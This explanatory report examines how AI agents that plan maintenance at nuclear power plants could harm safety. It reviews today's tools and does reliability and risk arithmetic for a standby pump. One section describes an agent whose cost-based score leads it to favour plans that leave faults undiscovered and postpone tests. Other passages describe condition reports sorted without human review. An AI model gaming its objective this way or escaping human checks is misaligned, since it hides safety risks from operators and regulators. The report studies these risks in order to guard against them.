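# Safety assurance for AI agents that plan maintenance in nuclear power plants

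## How does a nuclear plant decide what to maintain, and why does it matter for safety?

A nuclear power plant contains thousands of pumps, valves, motors, breakers and sensors, and all of them wear. Maintenance planning means deciding which of them to test, repair or replace, and when. Plant staff do this today under detailed procedures, with help from databases and scheduling software. Utilities have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to sort defect reports and diagnose equipment. An AI maintenance agent would go further by working through several planning steps towards a goal and proposing, or itself deciding, which equipment to maintain and when. Safety assurance for such an agent means showing, with evidence a regulator can examine, that its plans will not leave the plant less able to prevent or withstand an accident.

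The licensee, the organisation that holds the plant's operating licence, is responsible for showing this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told other governments in *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention* (2026) that the licensee has primary responsibility for safety.

### Layers of protection and the equipment behind them

After a reactor's chain reaction stops, radioactive products in the fuel keep releasing heat for weeks, and without cooling the fuel can melt. Designers assume that any single machine or barrier might fail, so they put several independent ones between the fuel and the public, an approach called defence in depth. Sound design and maintenance prevent faults, and control systems bring the plant back to its normal operating range after a disturbance. If an accident begins, standby systems shut the reactor down and cool it, a containment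 building holds radioactive material in, and emergency plans help protect the people nearby.

Standby systems also rely on redundancy. A train is a complete set of pumps, valves, controls and power supplies that can do one safety job alone, and a plant has two or more trains for each important job. Suppose a plant has two standby cooling pumps, A and B, in separate trains. If pump A fails to start in an accident, pump B can provide the cooling. This works only while the two are independent, and maintenance decisions can undermine that independence. If a planner postpones the same bearing replacement on both pumps, that one decision weakens both. Standby pumps also sit idle for most of the year, so a fault can stay hidden until a test or an accident reveals it.

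Both pumps are safety-related equipment, which operators rely on to shut the reactor down, cool it or contain radioactive material during and after an accident. Much of a plant's equipment is not safety-related. At the Salem plant on the Delaware River, for example, large pumps push river water through the condensers to carry off the turbines' waste heat. Agarwal, Joe and colleagues (2022), in *Data Architecture and Analytics Requirements for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications*, class that system as important but non-safety-related, and chose it as the target for their work on AI in maintenance. Even so, if enough of those pumps stop, the plant may have to shut down suddenly, and it would then need the standby equipment.

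### One pump, from first report to final test

Suppose a technician starts pump A for a periodic check and measures more vibration than last time. The check is part of the plant's in-service testing programme, in which staff run standby pumps and valves at set intervals and compare the readings with earlier ones. This testing is compulsory in the United States because the NRC has written the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' testing code into its regulations (Godbole, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing*).

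The technician writes a condition report, which records the defect and starts the process of correcting it. Any staff member may write one. Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence*, mapped this process step by step, with time estimates from industry experts. They allow three minutes to check whether someone has already reported the fault and five to write it up, and they assume 6,000 condition reports per reactor unit per year.

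In US plants, a senior reactor operator on shift, who holds an NRC licence to direct the operation of the reactor, must decide without waiting for a meeting whether the pump can still do its job. The decision matters because the plant's licence conditions include technical specifications, which state which equipment must work, how often staff must test it and how long it may be out of service. If the pump cannot do its job, that time limit starts to run. For one train of emergency cooling the limit is often 72 hours, and if the repair takes longer, the operators must shut the reactor down.

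The report then goes to a screening committee, which typically meets daily and includes representatives from operations, engineering, maintenance, logistics and work management. The committee sets a priority by weighing safety significance, the effect on operation and the possible effect on core damage frequency, which is the estimated number of reactor core damage accidents per reactor per year. This description comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) document *Effective Work Management for Sustaining Operational Excellence at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), which is based on expert opinion and a survey with 40 responses from 13 countries.

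In a sample priority scheme in the IAEA document, the operator's first answer can determine whether a repair starts immediately or waits for months. Priority 1 work starts at once and continues round the clock. Priority 2 work is scheduled within about three weeks and priority 3 within about nine. Priority 4 work waits for the next suitable window, which can be months away, and priority 5 work is done when staff have time. The scheme lists vibration as a sign of accelerated degradation. If pump A no longer functions and its system has a shutdown limit of 72 hours or less, the job gets priority 1. If the pump still functions and needs only monitoring, the job gets priority 4.

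Committees also make mistakes when they set priorities. According to the IAEA, some organisations give high priority to a large share of new defects, which disrupts the schedule their mechanics have prepared for. Others label defects "routine" and never get to them. Any model trained on past priorities will be trained on these mistakes too.

If the committee accepts the defect, maintenance staff open a work order. Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that this happens for roughly one condition report in five. Work management staff and engineers then settle the scope. They decide whether to do the job with the reactor running or wait for a refuelling outage, and check how it would affect redundant equipment and whether it conflicts with a test elsewhere. A planner then assembles the work package, with instructions, parts, permits, radiation precautions and the test that will follow the repair.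 Small jobs, such as tightening the nut on a flange, are done without a package.

Planners note the risks of the work itself, such as lifting heavy parts near live equipment, and operations staff usually review the risk of the whole job. The two can differ, since replacing the pump's bearing may be harmless while isolating the pump or returning it to service is dangerous.

Schedulers next look for a week to do the work. Eskom's *KAA 721 Online Work Management Process* (2024), the procedure of a South African utility, has an 18-week work management cycle, alongside a three-year plan for preventive maintenance and a ten-year plan for major components. Schedulers need a week when mechanics are free, but for safety they also need to check what else will be out of service. If pump B is already open for work, opening pump A would clearly leave no standby pump. Other combinations are less obvious,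 such as working on pump A at the same time as the diesel generator that would power pump B in a blackout.

Analysts compare such combinations using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines equipment failures and human errors to estimate how often accidents would occur. They mark pump A as unavailable and recalculate the core damage frequency to see how far it rises. Before a refuelling outage, utilities also search the schedule for combinations of work and out-of-service equipment that would degrade safety or breach the rules, according to Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

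Before starting maintenance, US licensees must assess and manage the increase in risk that it may bring, under paragraph (a)(4) of the Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65. Callan (1998), then the NRC's executive director for operations, had asked the Commission to publish a proposal requiring licensees to assess the effect on safety before they take equipment out of service for maintenance.

Schedulers freeze the week's schedule, a certification meeting reviews and confirms it, and a workweek manager takes charge. Before the mechanics begin, operators close the valves around pump A, open its circuit breaker and hang warning tags, and a senior reactor operator or colleagues in the control room release the work. The mechanics replace the bearing and their supervisor approves the result. Operators then restore the pump, and staff run it again and measure vibration and flow. Once the readings are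 back in range, the senior reactor operator declares pump A fit for service, which stops the clock.

### Checking whether maintenance works at all

Beyond those controls on individual jobs, the Maintenance Rule covers the whole maintenance programme. The NRC published the rule in July 1991 after concluding that proper maintenance is essential to plant safety (*Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants*, 1995). It took effect five years later.

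Under the rule, licensees monitor how well their equipment performs. The NRC explains the purpose on its page *Operating Reactor Maintenance Effectiveness*. Safety-related equipment, and some other equipment, must be able to do its job. Failures elsewhere in the plant must not stop safety-related equipment from working, and failures that cause sudden shutdowns or needless starts of safety systems should be as rare as possible. The rule therefore also covers some equipment that is not safety-related.

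The NRC let licensees choose how to achieve all of this and made them responsible for the results. *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule*, a history from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, notes that the rule neither required new maintenance methods nor changed how often plants do preventive tasks. The rule therefore leaves some room for new planning tools, though technical specifications and the in-service testing code still fix many test intervals for safety-related equipment.

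### Calendar, failure or measured condition

Pump A was scheduled for maintenance because a test found a fault, but most work is scheduled by the calendar. Al Rashdan and colleagues assume about 7,500 work orders per unit per year, of which 6,000 are preventive and 1,100 corrective. These figures are rough and come from conversations with industry, but with proportions like these, an agent that planned maintenance would spend most of its effort on equipment with no reported defect.

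Three strategies compete for each machine:

- Corrective maintenance restores equipment that has failed or has a significant defect. Staff replace pump A's bearing after it seizes.
- Time-based maintenance follows a fixed interval. Staff replace the bearing every few years, whatever its state.
- Condition-based maintenance follows the measured state of the equipment. Staff replace the bearing when the vibration trend crosses a limit.

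US plants have long maintained equipment on a fixed schedule or repaired it after it failed, and Agarwal and colleagues link this practice to high operating costs. Cost is the usual argument for change, but safety is another, because every pump overhaul takes the pump out of service and creates a risk that workers will reassemble it incorrectly. One respondent to the IAEA survey complained of many unnecessary overhauls because the plant followed planned intervals and ignored running hours and the number of starts.

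Calendar-based maintenance has the advantage of happening even when nobody has noticed anything wrong. Under a purely condition-based plan, the pump bearing gets attention only if the sensor works, the data arrive, and a person or model reads the trend correctly. If any of these fails, there is no due date to send a mechanic to the pump. A plant can keep a maximum maintenance interval as a backstop, though this gives up some of the savings.

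### What makes an AI agent different

Condition-based maintenance uses diagnostic models, which estimate from sensor data how healthy equipment should behave or how far a known fault has progressed. Godbole and colleagues built one for reactor coolant pumps, the large pumps that circulate water through the reactor. They trained neural networks on data from a plant simulator, using 53 input variables to estimate the rate of a leak through a part called the thermal barrier. The model outputs only this estimate, so people still have to decide whether it calls for a repair this week or at the next outage.

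Ordinary scheduling software stores the interval and due date of each preventive task and issues a work order when the date approaches. It can also match jobs with available staff. It does all of this by following rules that somebody wrote in advance, so an engineer who doubts a result can trace it back to those rules.

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, using data and software tools, and may act on its own conclusions. Given pump A's readings, a maintenance agent could look up the pump's repair history, judge whether the pump still functions, check the technical specifications, draft the work order and package, reserve a bearing, pick a week, and revise the plan when pump B unexpectedly goes out of service. It might use a diagnostic model and the scheduling software, but the agent makes the judgements that connect them, so an early mistake can affect later steps. For example,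 if it misreads a trend, it may give the repair the wrong priority and schedule it months too late.

How far such a mistake gets depends on who makes the final decision. In human-supervised operation, a qualified person approves, or can stop, each consequential decision the agent makes. Under full autonomy, the software may be the same, but the agent's decisions take effect without human approval.

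The table follows pump A through the process again and marks what an agent could take over. The right-hand column covers only technical feasibility, not whether any regulator would accept the change.

| Step | Who decides today | What an agent could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Condition report | Any member of staff | Finding duplicates, drafting the report |
| Does the pump still function? | Senior reactor operator on shift | Gathering evidence and suggesting an answer; under full autonomy, the decision |
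| Screening and priority | Screening committee | Proposing a priority; under full autonomy, setting it |
| Work order and scope | Work management staff and engineers | Most of the step |
| Work package | Planner, with reviewers | Nearly all of the desk work |
| Risk assessment before the work | Operations staff, with the help of PRA | Running the calculations; the judgement is in dispute |
| Schedule | Schedulers, workweek manager, plant managers | Most of the step, some of it without AI |
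| Isolation and release | Operators | Drafting the paperwork |
| Repair | Mechanics and their supervisor | Records only |
| Test and return to service | Operators and test staff | Comparing readings with limits |

Al Rashdan and colleagues estimated how much labour cost AI could save on a similar list of tasks. The savings were up to 99.1% for planning, 85.2% for scoping, 67.2% for scheduling, 57.6% for screening and 40.1% for execution. These are upper limits, because the study counted the whole step as automatic in most cases where a tool would only speed up a human reviewer. It also warned that many of the planning tools were not ready. That assessment is probably out of date, since the trials included Mistral-7B, a small language model that current systems far outperform.

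They gave AI no credit for risk screening, which they considered too risky and complex to automate because it takes human expertise and extensive knowledge of the plant. They based this on judgement and ran no experiment to test it. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their list, which counts as fully automatable the steps that determine whether equipment is operable, how significant a defect is for safety, which technical specifications apply and how the work affects redundant equipment. For pump A, those answers are most of what a risk screener needs to know. If an agent supplies them all, the person who still does the screening is relying on the agent's description of the plant.

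## What do AI tools already do in plant maintenance?

Each AI tool that utilities and vendors describe today does a small part of this process. Most of these tools search records and summarise the results for a worker. Others sort condition reports, partly without human review, and a few diagnose equipment.

US nuclear plants have adopted AI tools quickly. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had an opportunity that year to bring AI into their operations, and that most did. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article at length. The count isn't specific to maintenance, and many of the tools counted find documents or help with filings to the government.

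### Assistants that search and summarise

Southern Nuclear, whose plants include Vogtle in Georgia, has had employees build tools on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes three that support maintenance. The Operating Experience agent, in use since June 2025, searches the company's records of past events and equipment problems. Teams responding to a fault use it to find out how colleagues handled similar ones, and it also helps staff prepare work packages. The Safety Advisor agent retrieves safety procedures and federal workplace-safety guidance, which planners can add to a package. "Safety" here mostly means protecting the mechanic from injury rather than keeping the reactor cool. A third agent helps managers draft plans for improving performance.

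Microsoft calls these tools agents, but they do much less than the maintenance agent described above. They return material when a worker asks, and the worker decides what to do with it. Burkett describes no case of a tool changing a schedule or issuing a work order. She is a communications manager at the company and reports thousands of documented uses and more than 850 active Copilot users, but no error rates. The user count covers the whole company, where staff also use agents for communications and human resources.

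The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) offers a similar service to the whole US fleet. Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, launched it in August 2026 after a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two parts. The Knowledge Assistant uses NRC guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The Operating Experience Assistant finds records of earlier events and lets users ask follow-up questions about them. NIVA also draws on unpublished industry information, such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

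NIVA's search engine is a family of models that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. The models match records by meaning as well as by keyword, so a planner who asks about a noisy bearing might find a ten-year-old report that mentions only "abnormal vibration at the drive end". If the search misses the one report that matters, however, the planner sees a sensible list of other reports and has no sign that anything is missing.

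Atomic Canyon also sells Neutron, which applies the same kind of search to a plant's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. The Diablo Canyon plant in California installed it in late 2024. The plant's owner wanted to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA and aims to start a pilot before the end of 2026. If the assistant suggests causes for a fault, it will influence maintenance decisions more directly than a search engine does, because the suggested cause affects which repair the planner writes up.

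### Software that sorts condition reports

Nuclearn, a start-up whose two founders used to work at nuclear plants, sells a product called CAP AI. CAP stands for corrective action programme, the system a plant uses to record and fix problems. CAP AI categorises each condition report and sends it to the group that should deal with it. For pump A, it would do part of the screening committee's work.

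It is unclear how much human review remains, because Nuclearn has described it in two ways. Jerrold Vincent, its co-founder and chief financial officer, said in Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* that plants used to have a team of people for this job and that "we can do it automatically". But in Appleyard's *Working smarter in nuclear*, he said that users are always in control and verify the output before they submit it. Both statements could be true of different products. An engineer who asks for a draft procedure will presumably read it, but a plant saves much less time if someone has to check every automatic classification.

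SJF Ventures, which partly owns Nuclearn, claims in its post *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* that AI processed 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports. It attributes this automatic sorting to CAP AI and a second Nuclearn tool, which evaluates reports under the Maintenance Rule. It also claims a saving of more than 5,600 engineering hours and 99.95% accuracy in "regulatory-critical decision support". The post doesn't name a plant or give a date or method for these figures.

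If the software handled 87% of the 38,000 reports, that is about 33,000, and 5,600 hours spread over them is roughly ten minutes each. This is plausible, since Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* assumes 15 minutes of manual screening per report. It also assumes about 40 reports a day, so 38,000 reports would be about two and a half years' worth. But the same estimate assumes that the software screens only about half of the reports automatically, so the 87% may come from an unusually good case or from counting two tools together.

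A plant can choose, within limits, what percentage of reports to classify without human review. Classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each answer, so the plant can accept the high-scoring answers and send the rest to people. If it accepts lower scores, fewer reports will be reviewed and more will be misclassified. The percentage of reports handled automatically therefore means little without the error rate at the same setting.

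The 99.95% accuracy figure is harder to interpret because SJF does not say which decisions it covers or how many real failures of important equipment the software missed. Suppose that 100 of the 38,000 reports describe such failures. Software that missed 19 of them, almost one in five, and classified every other report correctly would still be 99.95% accurate.

Nuclearn's competitors include Jensen Hughes, an engineering consultancy. Its sales material, *Data Advisr™ AI-Driven Maintenance + CR Processing for Nuclear Facilities*, advertises a platform that screens, classifies and routes condition reports and cuts review time by up to 80%. A cut in review time suggests that people still review the reports, but faster.

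It is hard to say how widely plants use automatic sorting. According to SJF, roughly half of the US fleet uses CAP AI. In September 2025, Nuclearn claimed that more than 65 reactors worldwide used its products (De Chant, 2025, *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI*), whereas IEEE Spectrum reports more than 65 US partners and Appleyard reports more than 50 facilities in three countries. These last three counts use different units and cover all of Nuclearn's products, including some unrelated to condition reports.

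### How PRO-AID diagnoses a fault

Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has developed PRO-AID, a diagnostic program for plant equipment. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a design in which physics-based models find the fault and a language model only explains it, although some press accounts give the impression that generative AI does the monitoring.

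PRO-AID runs a digital twin, a simulation of how the equipment should behave, and compares it with live sensor data. A mismatch indicates a fault. It then identifies which faults could have caused the pattern of mismatches and gives each a probability.

In another example with pump A, the flow meter shows 20% less flow than usual, but the motor current and the pressure rise across the pump are both normal. Given the physics of the pump, that pressure rise should occur at normal flow. A blocked pipe would have changed the pressure too, so a faulty flow meter is the most likely explanation. A planner who relied on the meter alone might have opened up a healthy pump.

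A second component, which Argonne calls a symbolic engine, turns this reasoning into a structured record and restricts what the language model can put in its answer. The model then explains the fault in ordinary language. The operator can ask it questions about the system and its sensors, but still decides what to do.

According to Argonne, the symbolic engine eliminates hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce when they lack information. If it works as intended, the explanation will match the diagnosis, but the diagnosis can still be wrong. For example, if engineers fit a new impeller to the pump and nobody updates the simulation, PRO-AID may report a fault that doesn't exist, and the language model will explain it as fluently as a real one.

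The evidence for PRO-AID is limited so far. Argonne's engineers tested it on a facility for sodium-cooled reactor components, where it identified a faulty sensor and explained the problem to the operators. They took this to show that it can be trusted in complex systems, but one sensor on a test loop is weak support for such a broad conclusion. PRO-AID has also been through a mock regulatory review, which is relevant to safety cases.

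Richard Vilim, a senior nuclear engineer at Argonne, expects such tools to affect staffing. In Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, he said that a plant need not replace a retiring worker if a machine takes over some lower-level tasks. That would save money, but the plant would also have one fewer person who could notice when the tool's diagnosis is wrong.

### Outside the United States

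Most of the public evidence on these tools comes from US companies and the English-language trade press. It doesn't show how much French or South Korean utilities automate.

Nuclearn's chief executive, Brad Fox, claims "strong traction" at sites under the Canadian regulator. Appleyard's introduction lists the UK among the countries where plants have deployed Nuclearn's platform, but in the interview Fox says only that the company is starting to engage customers there. Innovate UK Business Connect (2024) described text analysis, such as finding patterns in incident reports and inspection records, mainly as a possibility.

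In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented ADANES, a five-layer AI system meant to control reactors from design through to decommissioning, according to Zaremba (2026) in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*. ADANES is a plan for a new kind of nuclear system and offers no evidence about maintenance at existing Chinese plants.

### Does any tool schedule or release work?

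None of the utilities or vendors above describes a deployed system that sets the maintenance schedule or releases work by itself. IEEE Spectrum reports that output from Nuclearn's and NIVA's language models goes to humans and that the models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". An unpublicised exception may exist, but a vendor with such a product would have reason to advertise it.

| Tool | Input | Output | What happens next |
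|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Nuclear's Operating Experience agent | The company's records of past events | Relevant cases | A planner or response team decides |
| NIVA | NRC and industry documents, operating experience | Answers and matching records | The user decides |
| Nuclearn's CAP AI | Condition reports | A category and destination for each | Some reports apparently move on without human review |
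| Data Advisr | Condition reports | Classification and routing | Staff review, in less time |
| PRO-AID | Sensor data and physics models | Likely faults with an explanation | An operator decides; tested on a test loop |

Outage planning is the existing use closest to scheduling. Fox told Appleyard that maintenance planners use Nuclearn's platform to streamline outage scoping, which means deciding what work to include in an outage. He did not say whether the software proposes the work or only gathers documents for the decision.

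Wider automation was still at the planning stage in early 2025. Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) treats automated work management as an emerging technology, alongside drones and digital twins. The plan drew on discussions with a large North American utility.

The American Nuclear Society's *A Gateway to Artificial Intelligence for the Nuclear Industry* imagines a future assistant that can advise whether to fix a pump now, replace it or wait. It would give scored recommendations, and once a person chose one, a series of automated transactions would follow. That would be a maintenance agent in human-supervised operation, where a single click by the person would start all the later steps.

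Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, says people will take part in running nuclear plants for a very long time, because nobody wants a machine to make decisions that could affect operations. His comments appear in IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum article. People could disagree about whether sorting condition reports is already a decision that could affect operations.

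### Is it only paperwork?

Nuclearn's founders present their product as a way to reduce administrative work. Fox told Appleyard that nuclear plants are overstaffed because of documentation, compliance and procedure writing, not safety or operations. Vincent said that most of his work at plants had been matching patterns and "wasn't technical".

AI tools can draft licence applications, which a company uses to show the regulator that a plant is safe before it can operate. In a US Department of Energy test, a team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page application in one day, instead of the usual four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra object to this kind of use in a report for the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, arguing that safety documents are part of safety. An engineer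 who spends weeks writing an application may discover a gap in the analysis, which could be missed if software produces the same pages without anyone working through the reasoning.

This clearly doesn't apply to some maintenance records. One Nuclearn tool classifies work as capital spending or running expense, and a mistake there is an accounting error. Many condition reports are also trivial. They cover anything from broken office chairs to broken piping, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*.

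Sorting condition reports is a safety task. Jensen Hughes' *Using Machine Learning to Mitigate Risk in Nuclear Power Plants* explains that an engineer must review every report to see whether equipment important to safety has failed to do its job. A plant may file 10,000 to 20,000 reports a year. Some failures are obvious, such as a loss of power to a critical component, and others are subtle, such as a part that no longer works at full capacity.

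Suppose a technician reports that pump A took longer than usual to reach full flow and then ran normally. If the software files this as routine, mechanics may not look at the pump until its next test. The licensee also records no failure, so the figures it uses to judge its maintenance under the Maintenance Rule look better than they should. The senior reactor operator may still catch the problem when deciding whether the pump can do its job, if that decision stays separate from the automatic sorting.

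Nuclearn's own marketing supports this reading, because it describes a backlog of unprocessed work in a nuclear plant as a risk as well as an inefficiency. If so, a report that software has processed wrongly is also a risk. According to Latitude Media, Nuclearn also helps staff assess whether a change to the plant needs the NRC's approval, and a wrong answer could leave the NRC unaware of a change.

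The analogy with licensing has limits. The regulator examines a licence application before one large decision, whereas a condition report is one of thousands, and a later test of the pump can expose a mistake in it. But no regulator reads each report before the plant acts on it, so the plant's own screening has to catch most errors.

Khlaaf and Guerra's concern about confidentiality applies more directly to plant maintenance. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Nuclear power entirely in the hands of AI!*, they warn that technology companies are seeking access to large sets of sensitive nuclear data and that moving such data to cloud services adds further threats. Maintenance histories are sensitive because they show which equipment is weak and when it is out of service. Nuclearn offers both on-site and hosted versions, so a licensee can avoid part of this risk by choosing the on-site one.

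Supporters also argue that the tools can improve safety. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents. He told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that it gets him perhaps 70 to 90% of the way to a finished document, that an expert must check the result, and that the time saved can be spent developing and testing safety measures. For condition reports, the benefit depends on how the software's mistakes compare with those of tired engineers working through 40 reports a day. SJF's account of the 38,000 reports doesn't include an error rate for the engineers, so it can't be used to make that comparison.

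## How can a wrong maintenance plan harm safety, and by how much?

A wrong maintenance plan can raise the chance that something disrupts the reactor's normal operation, or lower the chance that standby equipment works when that happens. Either effect can go unnoticed for months, because a plant generates the same amount of electricity whether or not its standby pump works.

With no maintenance agent known to be setting schedules, the evidence comes from general experience with maintenance, reliability mathematics and hypothetical examples.

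### Needed work that comes too late

In the pump A example, vibration is rising, but a maintenance agent forecasts that the bearing will last until the refuelling outage nine months away and postpones the replacement. If the forecast is wrong, a periodic test may reveal the problem before the pump is needed, but the test is short, and in an accident the pump may have to run for a day or more. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the NRC's handbook for working out how dangerous an equipment failure was, usually uses a running time of 24 hours. A worn bearing could therefore pass the test and still seize within the first day of an accident.

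A defect that the agent ranks too low may lack the date and reason that a postponed job has, which an engineer could challenge. The error also affects other plans. Schedulers who see no serious defect on pump A will assume that it can cover for pump B, and may take pump B out of service for a week of planned work. Under NUMARC 93-01, the US industry's guideline on the Maintenance Rule, licensees should first look for significant performance problems in the equipment that will stay in service, but this check will miss the defect if the records show that pump A is healthy.

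Too little work on ordinary equipment can also strain the safety systems. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission give a hypothetical example in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). An operator installs an AI system on the turbine side of the plant, where steam drives the generator, to analyse maintenance data and determine whether the plant can cut certain maintenance items. With less maintenance, the turbine becomes more likely to trip, or shut itself down, when nothing is wrong. The reactor then trips too, because its heat has lost its normal outlet. Each reactor trip places a demand on the reactor's safety systems, and a key safety principle is that plants should not stress those systems unduly.

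The three regulators sort AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious their failure would be. They use the turbine example to illustrate the less serious half, where a failure has minimal or no direct effect on safety. A reviewer who looked only at the equipment in the agent's scope would see a turbine, which is not safety-related, and might ask for little evidence. The regulators warn that existing engineering practice may not identify secondary effects like the one in the turbine example. They place tools that help to maintain safety systems in the more serious half, where a hidden error could significantly affect safety and staff need a robust way to verify the output before acting on it.

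The example includes no figures. The Maintenance Rule offers some protection because it requires licensees to monitor failures that cause sudden shutdowns, but monitoring can prompt a response only after the extra trips have begun.

### Work that does harm

An agent could also harm safety by scheduling too much maintenance. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, workers doing tests or maintenance may restore equipment to service incorrectly, remove the wrong component or introduce a defect that causes a failure later. After a needless overhaul of pump A, for example, an operator might leave a valve closed in its suction pipe. The test that follows the work should detect this, but it is less likely to detect a slightly misaligned shaft, which can take months to ruin the new bearing.

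Tests involve a similar trade-off. Park (2012) modelled how often to test a standby unit, and notes that frequent tests are more likely to reveal a failure but may wear the unit out faster, and that starting a test can itself cause a failure. An agent that aimed only to find faults would therefore test too often.

Even necessary jobs can reduce safety if they coincide. An agent that groups work to save labour could create overlaps that schedulers now check for, such as taking pump A out of service at the same time as the diesel generator that supplies pump B. Grouping can also return both pumps to service with the same defect. If one mechanic fits the wrong bearing to pump A on Monday and to pump B on Tuesday, both may fail in the same accident. This is called a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent items fail for the same reason.

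### The agent as a shared cause

An agent that plans work on both pumps can be a shared cause of failure. Suppose two human planners, one for each pump, each have a 1 in 100 chance of misjudging a worn bearing. If they judge independently, the chance that both pumps get a wrong plan is 1 in 10,000. If a single agent with the same error rate judges both bearings, using the same model and similar data, the chance may be close to 1 in 100. The real difference is probably smaller, because human planners follow the same procedures and attend the same meetings, so their mistakes are not fully independent.

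The three regulators point out that AI systems installed at several reactor sites could also suffer a common-cause failure. A human planner's misjudgement normally affects one plant, whereas a faulty model could postpone the same valve inspection at every plant that uses it. A shared model has the advantage that once one plant discovers the error, the vendor can correct it everywhere. This works well if a failed test reveals the error before the equipment is needed, but badly if the error is discovered only when a storm cuts off grid power to several plants at once and they all need their standby equipment.

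### Why an agent might prefer a bad plan

Developers often give an agent its goal as a numerical score, such as the value of the electricity sold minus the cost of maintenance. Pump A produces no electricity, so a silent failure leaves this score unchanged, while every overhaul lowers it. Testing can lower the score even more, because a test that finds a fault starts the 72-hour clock and may force a shutdown, which costs far more than the test. Plans that leave faults undiscovered therefore score higher.

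The testing code and technical specifications set many test intervals, so a US licensee could not let an agent stop testing pump A. The agent would still have discretion over priorities, overhaul dates and how thoroughly mechanics inspect the pump, and the same bias would affect all these decisions.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* aims for "cost-effective automation without compromising plant safety and reliability". Engineers still have to turn "without compromising" into something software can compute. They could subtract a huge penalty from the agent's score for core damage, but core damage is so rare that the agent would have no experience of the penalty to learn from. If each of the 94 US reactors had a core damage frequency of 0.00001 per year, the fleet would average one such accident about every thousand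 years, so the penalty would have to be based on the calculated risk of core damage.

The three regulators believe that developers should be able to verify, before deployment, that safety is the top priority in the decision-making algorithms. This seems realistic for scheduling software with a written objective that an engineer can read. It is much harder for an agent built on a language model, whose priorities come partly from training and aren't written in its code. The regulators don't specify how a licensee would confirm after deployment that the agent's decisions still match the intended priorities.

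Good maintenance makes all of this harder, because it leaves few failures to learn from. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand give an example from industrial safety systems outside the nuclear sector. A component has hidden failures at a rate of two per million hours, and staff test it once a year. On average, it passes about 56 tests before one reveals a failure. With 25 such components, staff would find a failure roughly every two years. A model trained on one plant's records might have only a handful of examples of any given type of failure, and none of the rarest.

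The records can also be misleading. At a well-run plant, mechanics replace the bearing whenever vibration rises, so the pump rarely fails. A model trained on those records could learn that pumps with high vibration rarely fail, and recommend delaying the replacement. Showing that this is wrong would require data on vibrating pumps that nobody repaired, and a well-run plant has hardly any. Pooling data from many plants would help with rare failures, but would not remove this bias if all the plants repair their pumps promptly.

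A model is also hard to test well when there are few failures. Jensen Hughes claimed in a 2021 post that its classifier missed none of the condition reports with high safety significance in an independent set, but did not say how many such reports the set contained. If there were ten, a classifier that misses one in ten on average would still catch all of them about 35% of the time.

A bad plan can look successful for years. Suppose an agent's postponements double the failure rate of each of two standby pumps, from 0.00001 to 0.00002 per hour. The chance that neither pump fails in three years drops from about 59% to about 35%, so three years without a failure would give the licensee little evidence that the plan is safe.

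PRA can provide a value for each task when data are lacking. *Risk-Based Maintenance Modeling* (Vesely and Rezos, 1995) described methods for ranking maintenance tasks by their importance to risk and for quantifying how effective the maintenance is. An agent that used such a ranking would give pump A's bearing a high value even if no bearing had ever failed at the plant, but errors in the PRA would also affect the ranking.

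### How long can a failed pump stay hidden?

The effect of test intervals is the easiest to calculate. Let λ be the rate at which a standby pump suffers hidden failures, and T the number of hours between tests. The chance that the pump has failed is zero just after a successful test and grows steadily to about λT just before the next one, so it averages about λT/2. This average is the pump's mean unavailability, the fraction of time it could not respond.

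With a failure rate of λ = 0.00001 per hour, the pump fails about once in 11 years. If staff test it every 720 hours (30 days), its mean unavailability is 0.00001 × 720 / 2 = 0.0036, or about 32 hours a year. If an agent extends the interval to 2,160 hours, mean unavailability triples to 0.0108, or about 95 hours a year.

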